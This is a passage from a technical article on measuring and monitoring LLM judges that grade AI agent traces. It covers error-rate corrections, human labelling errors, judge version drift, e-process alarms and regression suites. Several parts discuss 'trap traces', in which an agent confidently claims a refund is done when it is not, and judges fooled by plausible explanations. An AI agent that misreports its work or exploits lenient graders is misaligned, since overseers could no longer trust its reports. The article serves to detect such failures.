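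The case study compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The benchmark's answer key took the place of a human panel, so the true accuracy was known. The study used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points. The shared correction took both error rates from Qwen's answers.

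| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw scores | Shared correction | Separate corrections | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

In all four rows, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its 95% interval excluded the true value. In biology, it confidently ranked the worse model higher. Correcting each model with its own rates avoided that mistake but gave little information, since the interval with Mistral Large ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ used labels from both models, but on only half of the calibration questions, so it needed no more labels than the shared correction.

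PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in biology but overstated its lead, probably because of chance in how the questions were split. The published error rates and their intervals imply that Gemma was about 13 points ahead on the calibration questions, and both judges were so weak on Gemma's answers that PPI++ relied mostly on the labels.

Fiedler recommends two checks. The first is J = q₀ + q₁ − 1 for each model, which shows whether the judge is good enough to correct. Paired discrimination also estimates J. The second is ΔJ, the difference in J between the models. A value clearly different from zero is a warning against sharing. In biology, with Mistral Large, J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so both checks gave a clear warning.

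These checks don't catch everything. In maths, the interval for ΔJ included zero with both judges, and the shared correction still failed. Fiedler accepts that passing the check isn't sufficient. A more specific weakness is that if a judge becomes more lenient towards one agent, q₁ rises and q₀ falls, and the two changes can cancel in J. If the judge in the running example is 5 points more likely to pass anything the second agent does, right or wrong, J stays at 0.7 and ΔJ is zero, but the old correction gives 0.67 for an agent whose true rate is 0.60.

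Something similar happened in engineering, one of two additional subjects. Mistral Large rejected 80% of Qwen's wrong answers but 64% of Gemma's, and it passed slightly more of Gemma's correct ones. The interval for ΔJ included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 21 points ahead when its true lead was 1 point. The interval for the difference in q₀ alone excluded zero, so a team that compared the two rates separately would have been warned.

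Fiedler also advises teams to report how they calibrated, give intervals for every rate, and weaken their claims when the checks look bad, instead of picking the method with the most favourable answer. The checks require labels for both models, so sharing saves much less labelling than it would without them. When two agents are close, it seems better to label a sample from each from the start.

### People make the same mistakes

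Every method so far treats the human labels as correct. If the panel marks some of the agent's failures as passes, the correction will reproduce that mistake.

Suppose the human panel passes every correct trace in the running example but also passes 80 of the 400 wrong ones. The panel's success rate is 0.68, and a perfect calibration will correct the judge's score to 0.68. The judge's measured error rates will also be wrong. If the panel passes exactly the same 80 wrong traces as the judge, the judge will appear to give no false passes, because each one will count as agreement with the panel.

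People miss errors in agents' work, often because the work looks reasonable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to check finished tasks by a web agent running on GPT-4o. Each participant saw the answer and one of three summaries with annotated screenshots, and could open the full trace.

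| Summary | Wrong answers identified | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Written explanation with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed logical. The flowchart, the summary that focuses most on the process, had the worst result, but each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

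Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions. In a study, 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, so a panel's confidence is poor evidence that its labels are correct.

Professional annotators had similar trouble in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, which tested a GPT-5.2-based grader called the Universal Verifier on 106 web tasks. Two or more annotators labelled each trace before seeing the grader's verdict, then read its reasoning and could revise their labels. They changed 34 outcome labels (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure.

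One annotator described giving too much credit to runs that looked methodical. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the right filters but chose a car even though the results showed a cheaper one. In another, the agent listed the services at a UPS location. The annotator accepted the list, which sounded like normal UPS services, but no screenshot showed them.

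These 31 changes don't prove that the annotators were wrong at first. People may defer to a detailed explanation, as the Claude judges deferred to a false expert note in the experiments by Brown and colleagues. Nobody outside the exercise decided which labels were right. The annotator who wrote about the UPS case did go back to the screenshots before changing the label, which is better evidence of an initial mistake than the change alone.

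### Blind labels and escalation

How good a judge appears can depend on whether annotators have seen its reasoning. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's κ (kappa), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Before annotators saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning, κ was 0.39 between the verifier and the annotators, and 0.57 between one annotator and another. After they saw it, the values were 0.63 and 0.53. The headline claim of *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, doesn't hold for the labels annotators gave before seeing its reasoning.

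*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a sensible procedure that keeps both the judge's and the human's labels. Meta uses it for agents that talk to businesses' customers. The judge and a human reviewer label each conversation independently. If they agree, the label stands; otherwise, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Top annotators then audit a sample, and a small group of experts can overrule them.

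The audits show how unreliable ordinary reviewers can be. For one agent, the published rates imply a sample of 78 conversations, of which the auditors judged 26 complete and 52 incomplete.

| Who labelled | Complete conversations passed (of 26) | Other conversations passed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 14 | 7 |
| Reviewer alone | 19 | 18 |
| Both, with escalation | 20 | 8 |

The reviewers wrongly passed about a third of the conversations that weren't complete. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 67% for failing every conversation. The combined process did best, but the sample is small and Luo and Gao report no significance tests.

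Escalation saves money by sending people only the cases where the judge and the first reviewer disagree, so it misses the mistakes they share. Trap traces are likely to produce such mistakes, because a report that convinces the judge may also convince a hurried reviewer. The audit should therefore include a random sample of the cases where they agreed.

Audits also showed that Meta's judges had been much worse than they seemed. When Luo and Gao first compared the judges' verdicts on live conversations with audited labels, J for detecting failures caused by the agent was −0.02, no better than chance. The judges had been in production for more than a year by then. Their individual measurements had looked acceptable, and human reviewers had been compensating for the judges' errors. J rose to 0.55 over later audits, but the team changed its judges, guidelines and reviewers during the same period,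 so nobody can say which change helped most.

The company checks its reviewers by hiding conversations with known labels among their normal work. It has moved more than 70 reviewers to other tasks based on regular tests. Late in the study, the reviewers' labels matched the audit on every measure. Luo and Gao treat this as a sign that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers, rather than evidence that the reviewers had become perfect.

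### What raters need to see

A panel can only correct for a judge's blind spots if it doesn't share them. If raters saw only Ana's request and the polite reply, they would pass the €120 refund as the judge would, and the calibration would not reveal the error. The panel should therefore see the full trace and any outside facts needed to grade it, even when the judge sees less. For a business agent, those facts include the merchant's price list and procedures. Without them, a rater can't know whether "we ship to that address in three days" is true.

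Raters can also disagree because the task is unclear. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ticket prices varied by day, and three participants each wanted a different calculation: one based on the average price, one on the highest price and one on weekend prices only. Such a case would be settled by a written rule rather than by more raters. Luo and Gao use each disagreement to decide whether to correct the label, rewrite the guidelines or improve the judge.

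People agree less often on how well an agent worked than on whether it succeeded. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, annotators working blind disagreed about the outcome of 22 of the 106 tasks and about the quality of the process in 29. A grader that scores process will probably need more labels per trace than one that scores outcomes.

### Comparing judges with people fairly

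Teams sometimes use several AI judges instead of a human panel and treat agreement between the judges as a sign of accuracy. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, using 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and daily life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, rated each answer. The average correlation for ratings of language quality was 0.36 between two judges, the same as between two people, but only 0.21 between a judge and a person, so the judges shared a standard that differed from the people's.

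Judges came closer to people on whether an answer met the task's checkable requirements, with a correlation of 0.42 between a judge and a person and 0.47 between two people. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared each judge with the average of all three people, the correlation rose to 0.52, which would make judges look better than a human rater. But an average is less noisy than one person's scores, so it is easier to correlate with. A fair comparison leaves out one person, then compares both that person and the judge with the average of the other two.

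The same study shows that calibrating on very few labels is risky. Mukherjee and colleagues rescaled the scores of two judges trained on human ratings of health answers, using a linear formula fitted to human labels. With fewer than about 40 labelled answers, the rescaled scores were unreliable, and the interval for their correlation with human ratings on other answers included zero. More labels helped, but one judge's rescaled scores were never better than its original ones.

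Rescaling a judge's scores with a straight-line formula can't change how it ranks answers on a single scale, unless a small sample makes the slope negative and reverses the order. This limits what rescaling can achieve, and such reversals may explain some of the damage from small samples. These judges agreed only weakly with people before rescaling, so 40 isn't a general threshold for judges of agent traces.

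Forty labels are also too few for most uses of the correction with q₀ and q₁. With 20 correct and 20 wrong traces in the running example, the 95% margin would be about 15 points, even if the judge graded an unlimited number of other traces.

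## When the judge itself changes

A correction built on last month's labels applies to the judge as it was last month. Since then, the provider may have updated the model, or a colleague may have edited the prompt. Suppose an agent's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls from 0.86 to 0.78 although nobody changed the agent. The agent's work may be worse, perhaps because customers now ask for harder things, or the work may be as good as before and the judge may have become stricter.

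To find out, the team can rescore an anchor set, a fixed set of stored traces with fixed human labels. The traces are the same, so if their average score moves by more than chance would explain, something in the grader must have changed. In the table below, the anchors averaged 0.84 before the fall.

| Anchors' average now | Change due to the judge | Change left for the agent and its tasks |
|---|---|---|
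| 0.76 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.84 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 0.81 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| 0.89 | +0.05 | −0.13 |

In the last row, the judge has become more lenient, which masks more than a third of the agent's decline. A more lenient judge can also keep the score steady while the agent gets worse, so it's worth rescoring the anchors even when nothing seems wrong.

The third row is less certain. If the changes on individual anchors have a standard deviation of 0.2, 200 anchors give the average change to within about 0.03, so the judge might not have changed at all. The subtraction also assumes that the judge's scores have shifted as much on the agent's current work as on the anchors. If the old judge is still available, the team can avoid this assumption by scoring a sample of current traces with both versions.

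### How large the shifts are

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese-language practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a 1,000-point scale. All five version changes in the study shifted the average score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its pupils' scores fall sharply even if their writing had not changed. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays brought this false decline to within about 13 points of zero.

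Detecting a shift took fewer essays. With 20 essays scored by both versions, a simple paired test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, took about 100 essays to detect.

The hosting provider cut off Sunkavalli's access to Claude Sonnet 4 during the study, so that model has no scores for the English essays. A team should rescore its anchors with both versions of the judge while both are still available.

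### Evidence that stays valid at every look

Providers don't always announce changes, so a team may want to check the judge continuously. An ordinary statistical test is a poor tool for this because every check is another chance for a false alarm. Even if the false alarm rate is 5% per check, a false alarm becomes likely over hundreds of checks.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a method that avoids this problem. People label the anchors once, before monitoring starts. The software then mixes them into the judge's normal work, for example by drawing one at random at every fifth position in the stream. If the current judge gives an anchor the score y and its human label is h, the gap statistic is

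g = (y − h + 1) ÷ 2

This is 0.5 when the judge and the label agree, and it always lies between 0 and 1. The baseline g₀ is the original judge's average gap over the whole anchor set.

The running measure of evidence is called an e-process, and it works like a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and bets that the judge has become stricter. After each anchor,

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(g₀ − g)]

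The stake λ can depend only on earlier anchors, and a cap on it keeps the wealth from going below zero. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals g₀ on average, so the bet is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches C to at most 1/C. The team can check the wealth after every anchor and stop at any time without raising that limit.

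Suppose the baseline is 0.52 and the judge's scores fall by 0.10, which lowers the typical gap to 0.47. With a stake of 1, each anchor with that gap multiplies the wealth by 1.05, so the wealth passes 100 after 95 anchors. Real gaps vary, which slows the growth, but the software adjusts the stake as evidence builds up.

In Li's first dataset, the judge scores five qualities of each response. For each quality, the software runs one bet on stricter scores and one on more lenient scores, which makes ten bets in total. It raises an alarm when any bet reaches 100, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10 × 1/100, or 10%.

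The human labels cancel out of the average change because each anchor keeps the same label, so a team could detect a change by comparing only the judge's new and old scores. It still needs the labels to find out whether the new judge's scores are closer to people's, since an improvement can also set off the alarm.

### Deciding what changed

A second set of e-processes watches the scores of new work for a decline. A stricter judge lowers these scores too, so this alarm may go off before the anchor alarm and wrongly point to the agent. Li therefore adds a guard window of W items:

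- If neither alarm goes off, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor alarm goes off first, or at most W items after the other alarm, the verdict is "judge".
- If only the alarm for new work goes off, or the anchor alarm comes more than W items later, the verdict is "system", meaning the product under test.

When the judge and the agent have both changed, the intended verdict is "judge". The agent may still have got worse, but the team can't measure that until it re-anchors the judge.

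Li tested the method on assistant responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset and summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Each run had 1,200 items, and the judge changed at item 300. The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 30% of new items, while a cheaper model scored them all. Li tested two real changes to the main judge. Replacing it with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most scores slightly, by at most 0.07. Giving it a stricter prompt lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR.

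The results below are for 200 anchors, one at every fifth position, and a guard window of 300 for the stricter prompt.

| Change | Dataset | Correct verdict of "judge" | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | HelpSteer2 | 60 of 60 runs | 498 items |
| New model | TL;DR | 50 of 60 | 555 items |
| Stricter prompt | HelpSteer2 | 57 of 60 | 370 items |
| Stricter prompt | TL;DR | 60 of 60 | 205 items |

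The shortest delay is about 41 anchors and the longest about 111. Two of the 60 alarms in the first row apparently came before the change. The new model was also a poor test of attribution, because it is a lenient judge and the second alarm responds only to falling scores. The stricter prompt was a fairer test. In the 120 HelpSteer2 runs with that prompt, including 60 in which the responses had also got worse, the method attributed the problem to the system in 10. With a guard window of 50, it did so in 29.

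With too few anchors, the method gave misleading results. In tests with 50 anchors, one at every twentieth position, the judge's scores were artificially lowered, and the method wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 98 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs.

The method raised false alarms on 3% of streams where nothing changed. An ordinary test that Li repeated after every anchor raised them on 75% of the HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of the TL;DR streams.

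Neither dataset contains agent traces. These delays matter mainly for unannounced changes, because a team that knows it is replacing the judge can rescore all 200 anchors at once. Li also pools the anchors across topics, which makes it harder to detect a judge that changes on only one kind of task. The method also tracks averages, so it can miss a judge that changes many of its verdicts while its average stays the same.

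### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, separate three kinds of change by describing a judge's score for an item x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) holds the judge's assessments of x on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, and w holds the weight of each criterion. The offset b raises or lowers the total, and g (not the gap statistic above) is an increasing function that turns the total into the reported score. A new version of the judge can move the scale's origin by changing b, reorder the items by changing the relative weights in w, or destroy the scale's resolution by making g nearly flat, so that almost every item gets the same score.

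The table applies the first two changes to three invented agent traces. The old judge gives equal weight to whether the agent followed the procedure and whether its reply was accurate. One new judge subtracts 0.10 from every score. The other weights the procedure at 0.8 and the reply at 0.2.

| Trace | Procedure | Reply | Old judge | New offset | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
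| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Adding 0.10 corrects every score from the judge with the new offset, but no similar correction works for the judge with the new weights. A and B both scored 0.70 under the old weights, and now A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.58, so no formula can produce the new scores from the old ones alone. B also now scores below C. Yet the average of the three scores is 0.68 under both sets of weights, so a monitor that tracks only the average would miss the change.

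### Three pairs of models

Zhang and Yang compared successive versions of three open models, whose weights they could hold fixed. The models scored 348 research proposals for which human reviewers had already recorded scores and flaws. Forty-eight of the proposals were anchors: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary.

Shifts in the table are in standard deviations. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they order every pair of items the same way and 0 if they order as many pairs the same way as the opposite way.

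| Models | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | τ, old against new | τ, old repeated | τ, new repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

For Qwen, the main change was the offset. A straight-line formula fitted to 40 or more proposals typically removed about 76–81% of the average difference. It did little to reduce the differences on individual proposals, but most of those were noise. When the researchers scored the proposals again, the new differences between versions correlated at only 0.25 with the first set.

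Gemma's individual differences were much more repeatable, with a correlation of 0.81, and the best-fitting straight line removed less than 8% of their spread. The new version was stricter on proposals that reviewers rated low and more lenient on those they rated high, and it agreed with the reviewers better than the other five models did. A judge can therefore improve and still give scores that aren't comparable with its earlier ones.

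Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Only the final score had failed, because its written explanations were still specific to each proposal and its lists of defects still distinguished clean anchors from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in the scores, and the same model gave varied scores when it reviewed code. A judge that passes a check on one task and prompt can therefore still fail on another.

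Missing knowledge doesn't seem to explain the differences. When Zhang and Yang gave the Qwen and Gemma versions the same facts about a proposal, the gap between versions barely changed.

### Recalibrate, rescore or withhold

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on anchors before a new judge goes into use. It asks three questions in order:

1. **Has the judge stopped distinguishing good from bad?** If more than half of its scores have the same value, or clean and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations, withhold the new judge.
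2. **Has the ranking changed?** If the two versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself on a second reading, rescore the old items with the new judge or keep the old judge.
3. **Has only the level moved?** If more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions differ, recalibrate the scores on the anchors.

To recalibrate a judge that returns only pass or fail, the team estimates its two error rates again and uses the new values in the correction formula. The team can rescore only if it has kept the original traces.

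The researchers set the thresholds after seeing most of their data, then tried them on two later pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro was more lenient than V4 Flash. The audit recommended recalibration for both pairs. On the larger set of proposals, recalibrating cut the share of decisions on which the GPT versions disagreed from 33% to 19%, but it couldn't change which proposals ranked in the top 30%.

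The second question is hard to apply. In all four pairs where the researchers measured both, including Qwen and GPT, old and new versions agreed less with each other than each did with itself. Read literally, the rule would call for rescoring every time, but the GPT and DeepSeek tests used only the thresholds from the first and third questions. A more workable rule would depend on what the scores are for. Recalibration may be enough to compare an agent's average with last month's, but choosing the best traces for training requires a single judge to rank them all.

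The anchors also give only a rough estimate of how far a judge has shifted on other proposals. Gemma shifted less on those than on the anchors, while GPT shifted more, by 0.73 standard deviations compared with 0.45 on the anchors.

### Newer versions and newer work

A newer judge isn't reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 on four sets of human judgements. Only two of the 18 steps from one model to the next brought a statistically clear gain; both were from the smallest Qwen3 to the second smallest, and none were among the nine MiniMax steps.

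However, two judges can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. The statistical test compares how many items only the old judge got right with how many only the new one got right. If each judge is right on 50 items that the other gets wrong, their accuracy is identical even though they disagree on 100 items. A team therefore still needs the anchors even when two versions have the same benchmark score.

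A judge can become less reliable when the agent's work changes, and rescoring old anchors can't reveal this because neither the judge nor the anchors have changed. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most judges trained on the responses of today's models had difficulty judging those of later models.

Netflix collects fresh labels to deal with such changes. Its judges check short explanations of why the service recommends a title. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly sample of about 300 explanations, weighted towards newer titles. At least three people rate each one, and the majority rating becomes the reference label. The team measures how well the judge and each person agree with the majority, and an alert goes off if the judge's agreement falls more than two standard deviations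 below the average person's.

No alert went off during a five-week trial. This is weak evidence that the judges were stable, because the limit can be loose. If three raters match the majority 95%, 90% and 85% of the time, the judge's agreement can fall to 80% without an alert. Each rater's own vote also counts towards the majority, which slightly raises the raters' measured agreement and makes the limit slightly stricter.

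The reviewers found problems that didn't show up in the numbers. Some explanations compared two stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every formal requirement but were still confusing. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix revises the guidelines for both the raters and the judges. A team with an anchor set would then have to relabel the affected anchors, or it would measure the new judge against the old standard.

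### Why some anchors should be trap traces

An anchor set drawn from ordinary work may also miss a change in how easily a judge is persuaded, because when an agent's report is true, a judge that accepts it without checking reaches the same verdict as one that checks it.

Suppose 10 of 200 anchors are trap traces, and an update raises the judge's false pass rate on traps from 20% to 60%. The judge passes four more anchors, which raises the average by only 0.02. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, judges changed about one verdict in ten when they read the same work again. At that rate, about 20 of the 200 verdicts would change even without an update, so a net rise of four wouldn't stand out. If the team kept 50 traps and reported them separately, the same update would raise false passes from 10 to 30.

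This argument is an inference, since no one appears to have tracked successive versions of a judge on trap traces, but several results make it plausible. In Zhang and Yang's study, a list of defects from a different proposal lowered Qwen 3.5's scores for clean proposals by 0.95 points and Qwen 3.6's by only 0.30. The update had made the judge less responsive to irrelevant criticism, and testing on proposals alone would not have revealed this change.

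Average accuracy can hide such effects almost completely. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on answers to questions about images, with and without a plausible explanation. The explanations lowered the judges' average accuracy by less than 2 points, but the share of wrong answers the judges rejected fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points. The judges had become more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, so their gains on right answers nearly offset their losses on wrong ones.

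Which judge looks stricter can depend on whether the answers come with explanations. Without explanations, GPT-5.4 rejected 35% of the wrong answers and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 28%. With a plain explanation, GPT-5.4 rejected 27% and Luna rejected 39%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 96 wrong answers, but a team that replaced one model with the other could draw opposite conclusions depending on whether its anchors included explanations.

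Repeating a question also doesn't measure how easily a judge can be persuaded. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), nine judges changed only 2–9% of their verdicts after trivial changes to the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest, at 2%, but when persistently argued with, it changed its verdict 44% of the time, the fourth-highest rate. Arguing with a judge is different from showing it a misleading trace, so this is only indirect support.

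Each trap anchor should come with its clean parent and, ideally, a successful trace with an equally confident report. Otherwise, a judge that had only become stricter would seem to have become harder to fool. The team could also run Li's e-process on the traps separately. Doubling the alarm threshold to allow for the extra set of bets would lengthen the wait for an alarm by only about 15%, because the evidence grows by multiplication. Splitting the same number of judge calls evenly between traps and ordinary anchors would cause a larger delay, since each kind would take about twice as long to produce the same evidence.

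## Building a regression suite for a grader

A regression suite can show which of a grader's abilities changed, because each case tests one ability and has a known correct verdict. An anchor set can show only that the grader's scores have moved. If a new version of the grader does worse on the suite, the team keeps the old one.

### The kinds of case

A case consists of a stored trace, the rubric that applies to it, the expected verdict, and a note explaining why that verdict is right. It should contain the raw trace rather than the text prepared for the judge, so that each run also tests the software that prepares that text. The examples below come from the refund desk.

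| Kind of case | Example | Expected verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trace | Ana gets €108 after every check | Pass | False alarms |
| Planted fault, with its clean parent | The same run without the eligibility check | Fail (the parent passes) | A type of error the grader can't detect |
| Confident false success | A real agent looks up the order, stops, and says the refund is done | Fail | Too much trust in the agent's account |
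| Honest failure | "I refunded too much. A colleague needs to correct this." | Fail | A badly broken prompt, renderer or parser |
| Harmless edit | €108 becomes €108.00 | Same as before | Sensitivity to irrelevant details |
| Repeated identical input | Ana's correct run, read five times | Pass every time | Random variation |
| Past grader mistake | A run that the grader once passed wrongly | The corrected verdict | The return of an old fault |

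Honest failures are so easy to catch that a grader should almost never miss one, which makes them a quick check that nothing basic has broken. The suite should include harmless edits to failed traces as well as correct ones, because otherwise a judge that passes everything would seem perfectly stable.

A grader's past mistakes are the easiest test cases to collect. Anthropic suggests starting an agent's test set with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, and the same approach should work for a grader. Anthropic also advises testing both when a behaviour should occur and when it shouldn't, so the suite needs correct traces as well as wrong but convincing ones.

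Another useful case keeps the trace the same and changes the rule. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of 1,000 grading criteria for health conversations, so every verdict should have reversed too. Verdicts reversed in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. Some of the reversed criteria may have been poor, since a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them, but that could hardly explain such low rates. For the refund desk, the team could use the run that paid €108 without an eligibility check, which should pass a rule about the outcome and fail a rule about the procedure.

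### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

Writing all these cases by hand takes time. In February 2026, the research organisation RAND released the Judge Reliability Harness, a free tool by Dev and colleagues that generates many such cases automatically. It has six types of test for ordinary text answers.

| Test | What the harness does | What a reliable judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Label flip | Rewrites an answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric | Changes its verdict |
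| Format | Changes blank lines, spaces or indentation | Keeps its score |
| Paraphrase | Changes the wording but not the meaning | Keeps its score |
| Length | Makes the answer longer or shorter with the same facts | Keeps its score |
| Stability | Submits identical copies | Keeps its score |
| Score levels | Writes new answers to match each level of the scale | Gives the intended score |

Agent transcripts need a more careful process. A planning model reads the transcript and the rubric, then lists changes to particular messages. An editing model makes the changes one at a time, while a third model summarises the altered conversation so that later edits fit earlier ones. A fourth model can check the result. The harness uses this process to plant violations and to repair transcripts so that they meet the rubric. Unlike Mohammadi's replays, the process doesn't run the agent's tools again,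 so an edited action may not match the stored tool result.

Dev and colleagues tested four judges on four benchmarks. FORTRESS and HarmBench contain harmful requests, PERSUADE contains school essays scored from 1 to 6, and AgentHarm tests how agents respond to harmful tasks. The table gives each judge's average accuracy on the three text benchmarks.

| Judge | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
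| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 61% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 62% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 62% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% | 74% | 79% |

Llama, the cheapest of the four, did best or nearly best on all three. But most tests used only ten items, and Dev and colleagues call the experiments preliminary.

They also conclude that formatting changes hurt the judges' performance more than wording changes do. The scores don't clearly support this, because they measure agreement with the expected label, and a judge may have been wrong about the original answer too. On PERSUADE, the judges averaged 35%, 40% and 52.5% on the three format tests, but they averaged only 37.5% on identical copies, so formatting can't explain the low scores. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing hurt performance more than formatting changes did.

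For AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5, whose written reasoning often contradicted the score it returned. Each test had 16 transcripts.

| Judge | Planted violations caught | Repaired transcripts accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 (87.5%) | 15 (93.75%) | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 (87.5%) | 15 (93.75%) | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 (87.5%) | 12 (75%) | 81% |
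| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 (68.75%) | 15 (93.75%) | 81% |

The gap between 87.5% and 68.75% is three transcripts, too few to show that Opus was the weaker judge. Combining the best three judges gave 91%, no better than GPT-4o or Llama alone.

The automatic edits also often needed human correction. Reviewers changed at least one message in 14 of the 16 transcripts with planted violations, but in only 2 of the 16 repaired ones. Dev and colleagues mainly blame the safety training of GPT-4o, the model that made the edits. A different model might do better, but a team should still plan for someone to read every generated trace before it enters the suite.

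RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness Overview* describes a review screen for this purpose. The harness also saves the full configuration of each run, so the team can later trace how it produced a case.

### Does the expected verdict fit the rubric?

An edit that is harmless under one rubric can matter under another. Adding relevant detail should lower an answer's score for concision but may raise its score for coverage. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, describe a tool that reads the rubric first and then designs tests to suit it. They check each generated case with three questions:

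1. Does the planned edit, with its expected effect, fit the rubric?
2. Did the generated text really make that edit?
3. Does the expected effect hold for this particular text?

For SANE, the answers were yes 81%, 71% and 99% of the time, with each percentage counting only cases that had passed the previous question. Multiplied together, these mean that 57% of the cases were valid. The RAND harness, run with the same newer model and no human review, produced 61% valid cases. With either method, about two-fifths of the suite would be bad cases if a team used every case generated. Three votes from GPT-5.2 decided the answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

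The two sets of tests also ranked judges differently. Ludwick and Hsiao compared each set's ranking of 11 judges with one based on human labels, for the task of checking whether summaries match their sources. The rank correlation was 0.85 for SANE and 0.10 for the RAND harness, on which good and poor judges had similarly high pass rates. The comparison wasn't quite even, because Ludwick and Hsiao built SANE and used 165 of its cases against 55 from the harness. Still, a high pass rate on generic edits seems to be poor evidence that a judge is accurate.

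The same problem can arise with agent traces. Swapping two of Ana's lookups is harmless if the grader checks only the outcome, but it may violate a procedure that specifies their order. The suite therefore has to record which version of the rubric each expected verdict belongs to.

### Inputs with nothing to judge

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that choose the better of two answers by submitting the same answer twice and counting any preference as an error. The title refers to the small current that a light sensor produces even in complete darkness, which engineers measure by covering the sensor.

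The main study used 102 questions and two judges. Each judge compared identical answers, then a good answer with a worse one, under both a neutral and a stricter instruction.

| Judge | Instruction | Preferred one of two identical answers | Chose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 59% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 87% |
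| Qwen3.6 35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79% |

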